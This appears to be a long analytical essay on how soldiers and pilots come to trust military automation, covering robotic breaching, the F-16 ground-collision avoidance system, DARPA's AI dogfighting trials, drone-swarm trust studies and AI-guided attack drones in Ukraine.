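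A questionnaire designed to measure soldiers' trust also had problems. It asked them to compare an AI system with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as covering a flank or avoiding fratricide. In the statistical analysis, one group of questions that should have indicated trust indicated the opposite. The researchers concluded that this version might not clearly measure trust, and they blamed some confusing questions.

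In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tested robots for breaching, which means opening a path through mines and other obstacles, often under fire. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, mine detectors and drone swarms used for the same task. An anti-drone turret could not act until a person authorised it. A month before the trials, the Army had selected four companies to build breaching prototypes that soldiers can control from beyond their line of sight. It plans an assessment in early 2027.

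Remote breaching would take the operator out of danger, but not the troops who follow the robot through the gap. They need to know how often the whole path is safe, and the share of mines cleared can mislead them. If a robot clears each mine with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it will leave at least one live mine in a path with 20 mines about 64% of the time. Even at 99%, it will do so about 18% of the time.

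### Soldiers as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers treat AI systems whose workings nobody can fully follow much as a handler treats a military dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind, but he trusts it because he has worked with it long enough to know what it does well and to sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency.

Under the proposal, future handlers would take part in the AI's training, learn what data it uses, and try to trick or break it. In the field, a handler would decide whether to "take off the leash" and could refuse if he thought a strike would endanger civilians. He would be responsible for the outcome, as a dog handler is. Afterwards he would help technicians diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining.

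Trying to make the machine fail is the most promising part. If Patriot crews had spent a few weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq looking for friendly aircraft that the computer would misidentify as missiles, they might have recognised the false alarm that led to the shooting down of the Tornado and the deaths of its crew.

The Marines gained less from familiarity with their robot. They knew its habits well enough to predict that it would end up in a ditch, but not how to stop it. A handler's intuition may also be of little use against an enemy's new deception. A frightened dog shows signs that a good handler has seen before, while a classifier working from corrupted data may look normal. Wood acknowledges that AI systems fail for different reasons from dogs, including programming errors and electronic attack, and that one fault can spread through a network to many machines at once. A software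 update could also change a system's behaviour overnight and make months of experience misleading.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) gives another reason for caution about comparing robots to dogs. A person who imagines a search robot as a loyal friend will misunderstand what is really a simple control loop. Wood would agree that a machine cannot be sincere. He compares robots to dogs mainly to remind soldiers that their partner is unpredictable, but soldiers may remember the dog's loyalty instead.

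The number of machines is a practical obstacle to trust. Shay noted in 2010 that each ground robot needed its own operator, so robots did not reduce the number of soldiers needed. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, the retired soldiers whose analysis Oliverio cites, argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when the brigade has many autonomous systems. A handler could not get to know every robot in a swarm as he knows one dog. He might get to know the program they share, but then his trust would depend on all of them behaving alike.

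Wood offers a sketch but no experiment, and calls for research on real teams. In a fairly simple experiment, an army could let some soldiers help train and break a robot, give others only its manual and test scores, and then have both groups use it somewhere unfamiliar. If Wood is right, the first group should be better at stopping the robot when it is about to make a mistake, and no more likely to stop it when it isn't.

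### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt propose "satisficing" trust, which means keeping trust good enough for the task instead of focusing on the relationship. Researchers have put much effort into repairing trust after a machine fails, for instance with apologies or explanations, but a review that Webb and Hunt cite found mixed results. Apologies work better soon after the failure, explanations work less well when the failure is severe, and no method is clearly the best.

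The amount of trust a team needs depends on what could go wrong. It needs much more trust in a drone flying near civilians than in a slow robot mapping an empty building. If trust falls short, the team can try to raise it or can reduce the amount required by giving a person more control. If people trust the robot too much for a difficult task, a warning about its limits can reduce their trust. Before a mission, the team would agree on when a human should take control from the robot. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as gaze, heart rate and how often people override the robot. Afterwards, the team would review whether another choice would have worked better.

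The Army had already taken a similar approach with SWORDS. Commanders could not quickly get anyone to trust a moving robot, so they fixed it in place, where it needed less trust. The soldiers at Fort Carson who worked by hand also reduced their need to trust a robot. Both cases show the drawback of this approach, since a team that keeps reducing the trust a robot needs may end up with an expensive machine that does little more than a tripod.

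Evidence that trust can be measured during a mission is thin. In one experiment, 22 participants each searched an area of about 200 square metres with two robots, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant complained that they would have died in a real gas leak, and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Participants felt that a robot that stayed close was part of the team, but they were more frustrated when a nearby robot did not respond.

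Webb and Hunt suggest that damaged trust made people coordinate less well with the robots, but a correlation cannot establish that. The measure could also fail in combat. When a soldier dives behind a wall, he stops moving in step with his robot and his heart races, whether or not he trusts it. Software that misclassified these signs as distrust might try to reassure him while he is taking cover.

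Soldiers can trust a robot enough for a mission even when that trust is unjustified. If a robot's classifier is right half the time, raising the squad's trust until they are willing to follow it would make things worse. Webb and Hunt's warnings about a robot's limits address this only if somebody knows those limits. Handing control to a person helps when that person has time to understand the situation, which Patriot operators often did not have.

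### The wrong people in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that a person should always make the decision to kill in close ground combat. He bases this partly on his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

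Ramos concedes that an AI system might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He objects to letting a machine make the decision rather than inform it. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that a soldier works out which from context and behaviour, while a computer only compares patterns. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." He does not expect more data to fix this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as structured airspace and the open ocean.

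One could reply that human judgement failed on that ridge, since Ramos had experienced soldiers, working radios and three reports that agreed, and still got it wrong. But the reports may have been less independent than they seemed. Suppose each was three times as likely if the people in view were enemies as if they were friends. Three independent reports would turn even odds of an enemy into 27 to 1, or a 96% probability. If the intercepts led the snipers and machine-gunners to expect an enemy, and their reports added nothing new, the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75%. The crew of the *Vincennes* may have reinforced one another's mistake in the same way.

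Such errors are common. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to the research organisation CNA. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the wider assumption behind arguments like Ramos's, that a weapon is unacceptable because it lacks human understanding or compassion.

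These figures do not show that a machine would do better. They give the share of casualties that came from misidentification, not how often soldiers misidentify people, and no machine was tested on the same scenes. A classifier might have classified the sickles as weapons too. Ramos also immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done.

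His exception for uncluttered settings is harder to defend. Patriot and Aegis crews made their worst mistakes in airspace and at sea, where he thinks autonomy may work. Friendly or civilian aircraft resembled threats in the data that the crews had or believed they had. This was a bigger problem than radar clutter, and it can happen in any setting.

Ramos says an AI adviser might have helped on the ridge. Twenty hours into the battle, he would have had to decide whether to believe it over snipers he knew and trusted.

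## Fighter pilots and automated flight

A fighter pilot who has passed out in a dive cannot weigh a machine's advice against other evidence, as Ramos could with his snipers' reports. Engineers therefore gave the F-16 the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes the controls without his input, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to him. Pilots initially disliked the idea. By 2018, four years after the US Air Force introduced the system, they had pressed so hard to have it on the newer F-35 that the service brought development forward by about seven years, according to StrategyPage's *Support* (2018). The Air Force now wants pilots to trust armed drones that will fly beside them, but these drones may face decisions that Auto-GCAS never has to make.

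### Why a warning was not enough

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. In a hard turn, G-forces can drain blood from a pilot's brain until he blacks out. At night or in cloud, he can lose track of which way is up.

Older F-16s could only warn the pilot to pull up. In June 2009, Captain George Houghton dived at more than 450 knots during a fairly routine night practice gun attack over a Utah range and did not pull up in time. Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot who describes the automatic ground collision avoidance system in *In the Seat With AGCAS* (2016), recalls that the older warnings usually came late and were sometimes false. Lyons, Ho and colleagues add in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) that an unconscious pilot can't respond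 to a warning, and a disoriented one may misread it or make the wrong manoeuvre.

Auto-GCAS uses GPS and a stored digital map of the terrain to continually compare the aircraft's predicted path with the ground below. If that path would hit the ground, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, or five times the force of gravity, until it is clear.

Jaros describes a 2016 case in which a student blacked out at 17,000 feet during a mock dogfight, with his afterburner on. After 22 seconds the jet was pointing almost 50 degrees below the horizon and going supersonic. His instructor had twice told him to recover and was making a third call when the system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The jet was losing roughly 1,000 feet a second, so it would have reached sea level in about nine seconds. There was less time than that to begin a recovery, because pulling out of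 a 55-degree dive at that speed and 5 G takes about 3,800 feet, before allowing for the roll and the height of the ground.

### Why the system waits

Auto-GCAS follows three design principles in order of priority. It must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, it must not impede the mission, and it must avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't save anyone when it is off. If it could prevent 98% of these crashes but a third of pilots switched it off, it would prevent only about 65%. A system that intervened less often and could prevent only 90%, but that every pilot left on, would save more lives.

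If a crash is 999 times as harmful as a needless pull-up, the firing rule described earlier would have the system act whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 0.1%, which would mean acting early and often. That calculation treats each pull-up as a separate event. In practice, each needless pull-up makes the pilot a little more likely to turn the system off, and the designers had to account for that effect too.

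The researchers therefore measured how late pilots would want the system to act. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but this team used time. The system had to act between the moment when pilots would no longer resent a pull-up and the last moment when one could still work. The team called this interval the "nuisance budget".

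Waiting also gives the computer better evidence that the pilot needs help. A pilot who is diving at a target on purpose will normally pull up before his own limit. If he hasn't done so by then, he is much more likely to be unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in something else. By acting late, the system avoids interrupting most deliberate dives.

### What made pilots trust it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They especially did not want an automated system to interfere, and they accepted Auto-GCAS much more readily once that worry subsided. They also valued the reliability they had seen in flight tests, and they liked the manoeuvre because it was the wings-level pull-up they had learned in training.

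Automated flight can closely resemble human flying. In an account by Air Combat Command, an instructor named O'Sullivan watched his unconscious student's F-16 roll upright and climb away less than four seconds before it would have crashed. He was relieved, but at first he could not tell whether the student or the system had recovered the jet.

Pilots can also see when the system is about to pull the aircraft up, because two arrowheads on the display in front of them move together as a collision becomes likely and meet when the system is about to act. Pilots therefore had all three of Lee and See's grounds for trust, including a good record.

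Fifteen test pilots are an unusual group because they help develop the machines they judge. In *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Richardson (2017) analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, conducted shortly after the system entered service. His results supported a model in which people use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Only about 17 of the pilots (12%) had experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system from training and other people's stories.

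Documented saves were therefore valuable evidence. The first came over Syria, and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that researchers working to improve trust hoped for more press coverage like it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues later interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) and found that most trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives. The pilots kept some healthy scepticism and tended to attribute faults to hardware. Like the explanations given to the students at Fort Sill, attributing faults to hardware protects trust in the software, even if the attribution is wrong.

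The system had saved four pilots by September 2016, Lyons said in the Air Force article *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* (Giardina, 2016). The highest count published since is 13 pilots in 12 incidents, from *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the total may now be higher. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

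Some of these pilots might have woken up or pulled out in time by themselves, but seconds from the ground that was unlikely. A pilot saved by Auto-GCAS can land and tell his squadron about it, but an air-defence system's successes are harder to recognise. In 1991, observers counted exploding Patriot missiles as intercepts.

### Interference and overconfidence

The pilots' main complaint was about strafing, in which a pilot dives at a target on the ground and fires his gun. One of Jaros's former students, who served in a test squadron, said pilots made many such complaints when the system was new. He thought a pilot would trigger a pull-up by coming in too slow and shallow, or too fast and steep, but not by flying the attack correctly. His squadron had three needless pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours, but with so few events, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per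 1,000 hours. Other jets flying in formation could also set the system off, but another test pilot said pilots could easily override it when that happened.

In combat, a needless pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the jet to enemy fire. This raises F and may give a pilot good reason to turn the system off. But the system's first save happened over a war zone, so switching it off there is also risky. None of these studies reports how often pilots switched it off in combat, which would be better evidence of their trust than interviews. Jaros says he has yet to meet an F-16 pilot who dislikes the system, but he had lost friends and colleagues to the kind of crash it prevents, and the pilots he quotes spoke in the same terms.

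Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots could trust Auto-GCAS too much. A pilot who believes it will always save him may fly more aggressively, and the arrowheads could help him judge how close he can get to the ground. Ho and colleagues found that the display might change how pilots fly. Pilots could take somewhat more risk and still be safer overall. If the system prevents 98% of crashes, they would have to get into otherwise fatal dives 50 times as often for as many to die as without it. An air force could check for a smaller change by comparing how low pilots flew in the same exercises before and after they got the system.

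### Software in a dogfight

Auto-GCAS flies the aircraft for only a few seconds. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to find out whether a pilot would leave a whole dogfight to software while he managed a wider battle. In a simulator contest in August 2020, a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. But the program had exact information about its opponent's position. It also made head-on gun attacks that training rules prohibit because of the risk of collision, so a pilot could admire its shooting and still refuse to fly with it.

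ACE researchers studied trust in the air by putting sensors in the cockpit of an L-29, a two-seat training jet. The software generated the commands, and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out. To the pilot in the back, who had other work to do, the software seemed to be flying the jet. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports that the programme assessed trust from how pilots used the AI's interface and where they looked. Presumably a pilot who trusted the software would concentrate on the battle, while one who doubted it would keep checking what the jet was doing.

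These measures are more direct than a questionnaire, but they record behaviour, which can have causes other than trust. A pilot may look outside because a sudden turn has made him feel sick, or keep his eyes on his screen because he has no time to check the machine.

The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take control, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. Unlike in the simulator contest, the software had to obey the safety rules that human pilots follow in training.

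That is an advance on the simulator, since a mistake could have killed the people on board. But the programme had flown only 21 test flights by then, and even if none of them had needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight. Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so a pilot who had learned to trust the software in January might have been flying with a rather different version in June.

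Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in an AI-controlled fighter jet in May 2024. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes the jet pursuing a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles an hour. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the software to decide whether to fire a weapon. His willingness to fly, with a safety pilot on board, is good evidence that he trusted the software to manoeuvre. But the flight was a poor test of whether he would trust it with weapons, because nobody had to work out whether the other aircraft was hostile.

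In early 2026, test pilots used AI on an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile, according to a Defense One report summarised by AIAA (2026), the American society of aerospace engineers. Evading a missile is closer to what Auto-GCAS does than dogfighting is, because the software responds to an immediate threat to the pilot, and an unnecessary turn is usually much less serious than failing to react to a missile.

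### Checking what the drones report

A pilot in charge of several drones may have to decide whether to trust their sensors. Scielzo and Lin put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator and gave each of them four drones. Their task in each mission was to destroy enemy air defences. There were five possible targets, some of them decoys, and a tablet showed a confidence score for whether each one was real, based on the drones' combined sensor data. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack.

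In some cases the researchers made the scores misleading. Participants could open the data from each drone and check the combined figure, but in half the missions they also had to avoid fishing boats that turned out to be hostile. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the flight, and the rating panel blinked after 45 seconds without an answer. Scielzo and Lin conclude that these ratings helped predict how people responded to the recommendations.

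The researchers had also hoped to infer trust from wrist sensors, but lost much of the data because of the simulator's metal shell. An air force using such sensors in a metal cockpit might have the same trouble. After each attack or classification in the simulator, participants received a report on whether they had been right. In combat, a pilot who fires at a distant radar and turns for home may not find out for days that it was a decoy.

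### One faulty drone among four

If one drone in a group misbehaves, a pilot may lose trust in all of them. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect, and they had found it in laboratory experiments. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which Lyons and his colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in fighter pilots.

Thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, the pilot watched four drones for errors, reported anything unusual, and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four scenarios one of the drones was unreliable, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly. Each pilot therefore judged 24 drones, of which four were faulty, 12 were good but flew beside a faulty one, and eight were good and flew in groups with no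 faults. A pull-down effect, in which a faulty drone reduces trust in the good ones beside it, would appear as lower trust in the 12 than in the eight.

The researchers found no significant difference. The pilots distinguished the unreliable drone from the others and kept trusting the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting they had different capabilities had no significant effect either, although Lyons thought the scenarios might not have given pilots enough reason to care about these differences.

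This is encouraging, because a pilot who abandoned three good drones over one bad one would lose most of his force. But 13 pilots are too few to rule the effect out. With that sample, a simple comparison of each pilot's two averages has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. The study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. Lyons called it one study with a pretty small sample and said others needed to repeat it.

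Telling reliable drones from unreliable ones also added to the pilots' work. They reported a significantly higher workload when dealing with the unreliable drone, and pilots who trusted the drones more reported a lower workload. In a real battle, a pilot watching one bad drone closely has less attention for the enemy, so he might sensibly send it home even if it still worked most of the time.

The pull-down effect is not always a mistake. Suppose one of four drones labels a friendly vehicle as hostile, and the pilot thinks the cause is equally likely to be a damaged camera or a flaw in the software that all four share. A software flaw would make the other drones repeat the mistake every time, while with a damaged camera they might still make it 2% of the time. The chance that another drone would mislabel that vehicle is then about 51%, so a pilot who went on trusting it because of its clean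 record would be badly overtrusting it. To judge how far distrust should spread, he needs to know what caused the fault, which he may be unable to find out in flight.

### Uncrewed wingmen in 2026

The Air Force's new drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are semiautonomous jets intended to fly with crewed fighters. According to *The Loyal Wingman Arrives* (2026), the Air Force awarded contracts for final development and initial production on 17 June 2026 to General Atomics, for the FQ-42A, and Anduril, for the FQ-44A. It did so before anyone could know how pilots would treat the aircraft in combat.

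Kendall said in July that simulations and exercises will be the key to building that trust (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The test pilots' experience with Auto-GCAS supports this, since seeing the system work was one of the main reasons they trusted it. However, a simulated enemy uses only the tricks its programmers thought of. If pilots practise for months against decoys that their drones can recognise, they may trust the drones too much in a war.

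Politicians have given airmen conflicting advice. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reports Kendall's case for machines over human operators. Two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). A young pilot could reasonably follow both by letting software fly the aircraft and keeping the decision to fire, but slogans don't define the boundary between those tasks. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) argues that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. These would at least establish who may delegate what.

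Manufacturers tend to present trust as a matter of demonstrating performance. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports remarks by Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, at an Air Force conference in September 2026. Hiatt argued that when many drones attack at once, a commander with only seconds to act must be confident that an energy weapon will work, so that he can save his scarce interceptor missiles. He said building that trust was not science fiction but "physics fact". He expects humans to be in the loop at first, and eventually to start the process and then step outside the loop.

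Engineers can use physics to show that a beam will disable a drone, but not that the drone is hostile. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no trouble destroying their targets, but some of those targets were friendly aircraft.

### How far the success carries over

Auto-GCAS makes an unusually easy decision, because a hill is always something to avoid and the evidence of an impending crash gets stronger as the aircraft approaches it. An unidentified aircraft can remain ambiguous until it is overhead. Auto-GCAS's practice of waiting until the last moment to act might still be worth copying. If a Patriot battery's computer had calculated the last moment at which a shot could succeed and waited until then, the Tornado's changing flight path might have shown that it wasn't a threat. But a battery that waits that long gets only one shot, and it may face ten missiles.

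Unlike the ground, an enemy can also adapt when engineers improve the software. It can build decoys, copy a friendly aircraft's movements or jam a signal, so an autonomous wingman's record in last month's battles may not predict how it will perform in the next one. Even Auto-GCAS relies on GPS, so false position data from an enemy could, in principle, make it compare the jet's path with the wrong terrain.

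The pilot's own interest matters as much. He bears the consequences of a needless pull-up, and a necessary one saves him, so he can decide for himself whether to accept the trade-off. When an armed drone misidentifies a target, the victims may be soldiers on the ground who had no part in the decision to trust it. Controllers who wanted a pilot overhead seem to have understood this difference. The pilot who sent the drone could also face an inquiry and a lifetime of regret, which a needless climb would not cause.

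Pilots would also hear about a drone wingman's successes less often than they hear about those of Auto-GCAS. Every pilot saved by Auto-GCAS can report it, and a mistaken pull-up is usually an annoyance that the pilot can describe at the debriefing. When a drone correctly holds its fire, there is no incident to report. Its successful strikes may be hard to confirm, while news of a single strike on friendly troops would spread across the force within hours. Pilots could therefore trust a drone wingman less than its record deserved, even if it chose targets as reliably as Auto-GCAS prevents collisions with the ground.

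Some of a drone wingman's jobs, such as avoiding the ground, keeping its distance from other aircraft and finding its way home, are much closer to what Auto-GCAS does on the F-16. Engineers could set limits for these manoeuvres by asking pilots what they would tolerate, as the Auto-GCAS team did, and pilots would soon see whether the drone kept to them. But a pilot who has watched a drone fly well beside him for a year may come to believe that it is equally good at recognising targets. Its flying is almost no evidence of that, so an air force that measures trust in its drones should ask pilots about flying and target recognition separately.

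## Drones in Ukraine under jamming and deception

In Ukraine, many small attack drones already use software to fly the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. Both armies turned to this software because jamming kept cutting the radio link between pilots and drones. Pilots value it most where they would otherwise lose the drone, and some still prefer to fly by hand where they can. If jamming no longer stops a drone, the enemy can try to fool its camera or persuade its operators to switch off equipment that works.

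### What jamming does to a pilot

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that carries explosives. Its pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles and steers it into the target by radio. A jammer fills the control and video frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the picture or the drone stops responding. This tends to happen near the end of the flight, because armies put jammers beside what they most want to protect. At long range, hills and the curve of the Earth can also block the signal.

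By 2024, jammers had spread from the most valuable equipment to ordinary vehicles and trenches, according to a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor. A Ukrainian official said most FPV units were hitting their targets only 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. In late 2025, Ukraine was still losing about 10,000 drones a month to electronic warfare and other causes, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025).

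Jamming can undermine a pilot's confidence even in a drone with no autonomy. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) recounts that he arrived excited, left "a bit disillusioned", and complained that the drones were highly susceptible to jamming. Such disappointment gives a pilot a reason to want more automation.

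### What the software takes over

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on abandoned warehouses in Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. A Russian drone team seemed to have moved into them. Jamming had stopped two ordinary drones, so a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. His navigator compared the camera picture with a map, and they agreed on a building. Lipa then flipped a switch that handed control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down, kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had hurt anyone.

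Other pilots use a module called Underdog, which the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other manufacturers' drones. The pilot takes off, flies towards the target area and places a cursor over an object on his screen. If he selects "pixel lock", the software follows that object and steers the drone into it. Early versions could do this from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the range had grown to 2,000 metres.

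The pilot can take back control unless the link is jammed, as a NORDA test pilot did just before his drone would have hit the company's car. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in about 72. A longer range lets the pilot hand over control before the drone reaches the jammers, but also gives a civilian more time to walk up to the target after the last human check.

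Some systems also help to find the target. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), Mex, a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, says his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he places his marker roughly while the drone is still two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts it onto the car. An enthusiast quoted in Martyshchenko's *Found It, Hit It* (2026), a Radio Svoboda report, called such help "super" because the AI can pick out a target a kilometre away that the operator may not be able to see. If the operator can't see the target, his approval adds little, since he is agreeing with a box on a screen.

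Ukraine says that a human must make every decision to strike. At the end of 2025, The New York Times reported that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, although some could identify targets by themselves at the end of a flight. In June 2026, a developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, said that drones had found and attacked the enemy without an operator in tests near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier (Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*). In September 2026, UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* reported that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

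### How many drones have it, and how often they hit

Ukraine acquired about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That was roughly 0.5% of the total, which implies about two million drones in all. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules, enough for 2.5% of a fleet that size. According to Axe, large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. Since spring 2026, the fixed-wing drones have attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front.

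Most published figures suggest that guidance greatly improves hit rates. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 think-tank study, puts the success rate at 10–20% without it and 70–80% with it. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports a rise from 30–50% to about 80%. DroneXL (2026) cites a sales pamphlet claiming that the Bumblebee drone scores direct hits in more than 70% of attacks.

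The size of the improvement depends on the hit rate without guidance. Guidance multiplies hits by at least 3.5 according to CSIS's figures, and by at most 2.7 according to Kirichenko's. Kirichenko's figures also match those of the Ukrainian official, who in 2024 gave 30–50% as the current rate and predicted about 80% for AI-guided drones. The prediction may have come true, or later writers may have repeated it as if it were an observed result.

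A hit rate also depends on which flights count. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 30 before their pilots can lock on to anything, and hits with 80% of the other 70, it has made 56 hits. A manufacturer could advertise a hit rate of 80% by counting only those 70 drones, while a quartermaster who counts all 100 would get 56%. None of these figures comes from an experiment that randomly assigned similar targets to software and to pilots.

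A National Guard drone unit commander known as Michael disputed the developers' claim that their software outperforms people. He said a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could also reach 80%, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), which summarised a *Forbes* report by David Hambling. Technicians told *The New York Times* that the AI-guided weapons were less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

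Both sides could be right, because the better choice depends on the pilot's skill and how often jamming cuts the link. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 80% of the time while his link holds and never after he loses it, and software hits 70% of the time either way. Without jamming, the pilot makes 80 hits in 100 attacks and the software makes 70. If jamming cuts half of the links, the pilot makes 40 and the software still makes 70. The pilot does better only if the link holds in more than 87.5% of attacks. A new pilot who would hit only 40% of the time with a perfect link should always hand over to the software.

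### When pilots keep control

Pilots who have a choice seem to reason much like this. Lipa's unit turned to the Bumblebee after ordinary drones had failed. Mex, describing a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, said that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it".

Michael's unit tried the software a couple of times and found the results "quite inconclusive". It could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, and locking on was especially difficult in summer. He thought it would be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. The software had trouble following soldiers through woods, and it could not aim for a tank's weak points, such as the thin armour at the back of the turret. His trust varied with the task and the season, which is what Lee and See mean by specificity.

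Commanders have been cautious too. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use virtually everywhere but could make mistakes. The Khartia Brigade used the Bumblebee in combat, but an officer who integrates new technology for the brigade compared progress towards full autonomy to climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building, and said "we are inside the building but only on the first floor".

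Many units have instead responded to jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The pilot keeps control until impact and can break off the attack if he sees he has made a mistake. The figure suggests that units value a secure link at least as much as autonomy, but it doesn't prove that they distrust software. Price and supply also affect which drones a unit flies, and the cable limits a drone's range.

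The clearest case of a force apparently dropping an automated feature is Russia's use of the Lancet, a loitering munition. Videos of its operators' screens used to show a box around the target and the words "target locked". In February 2024 an analysis suggested that the Russians had switched this guidance off, Breaking Defense reported. About a year later, Hambling wrote that the problems with the lock-on function seemed to have been solved and that crews were using it in about a third of attacks. The videos do not show whether crews, commanders or the manufacturer turned it off. But if these reports are right, reliance on the Lancet's guidance fell after failures at the front and recovered once engineers had fixed it.

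This outcome was much better than Patriot's after 2003, possibly because a drone failure has smaller consequences. When a drone misses, the unit usually loses one cheap aircraft and can launch another within minutes. A second drone often films the result. Pilots can therefore watch a repaired system succeed many times, whereas an air-defence crew may fire only twice in a war.

No one seems to have published a measure of how quickly news of a failure spreads between units. The manufacturer NORDA publicises successes by posting its modules' hits on a company bulletin board. A pilot who hears about successes from the manufacturer and about failures only from friends could trust a new product too much at first and then too little.

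### Strikes on their own side

There is little public evidence about self-guiding drones hitting their own side, but this doesn't necessarily mean it rarely happens. A drone that loses its link may leave no record of its last seconds unless someone else is filming, and neither army gains by publicising such an accident.

A NORDA test in western Ukraine showed how a pilot could lock a drone on to his own position. The test pilot turned his unarmed drone towards the van he was sitting in. As the cursor passed over the van, he could briefly have locked on to it, but he chuckled and steered away.

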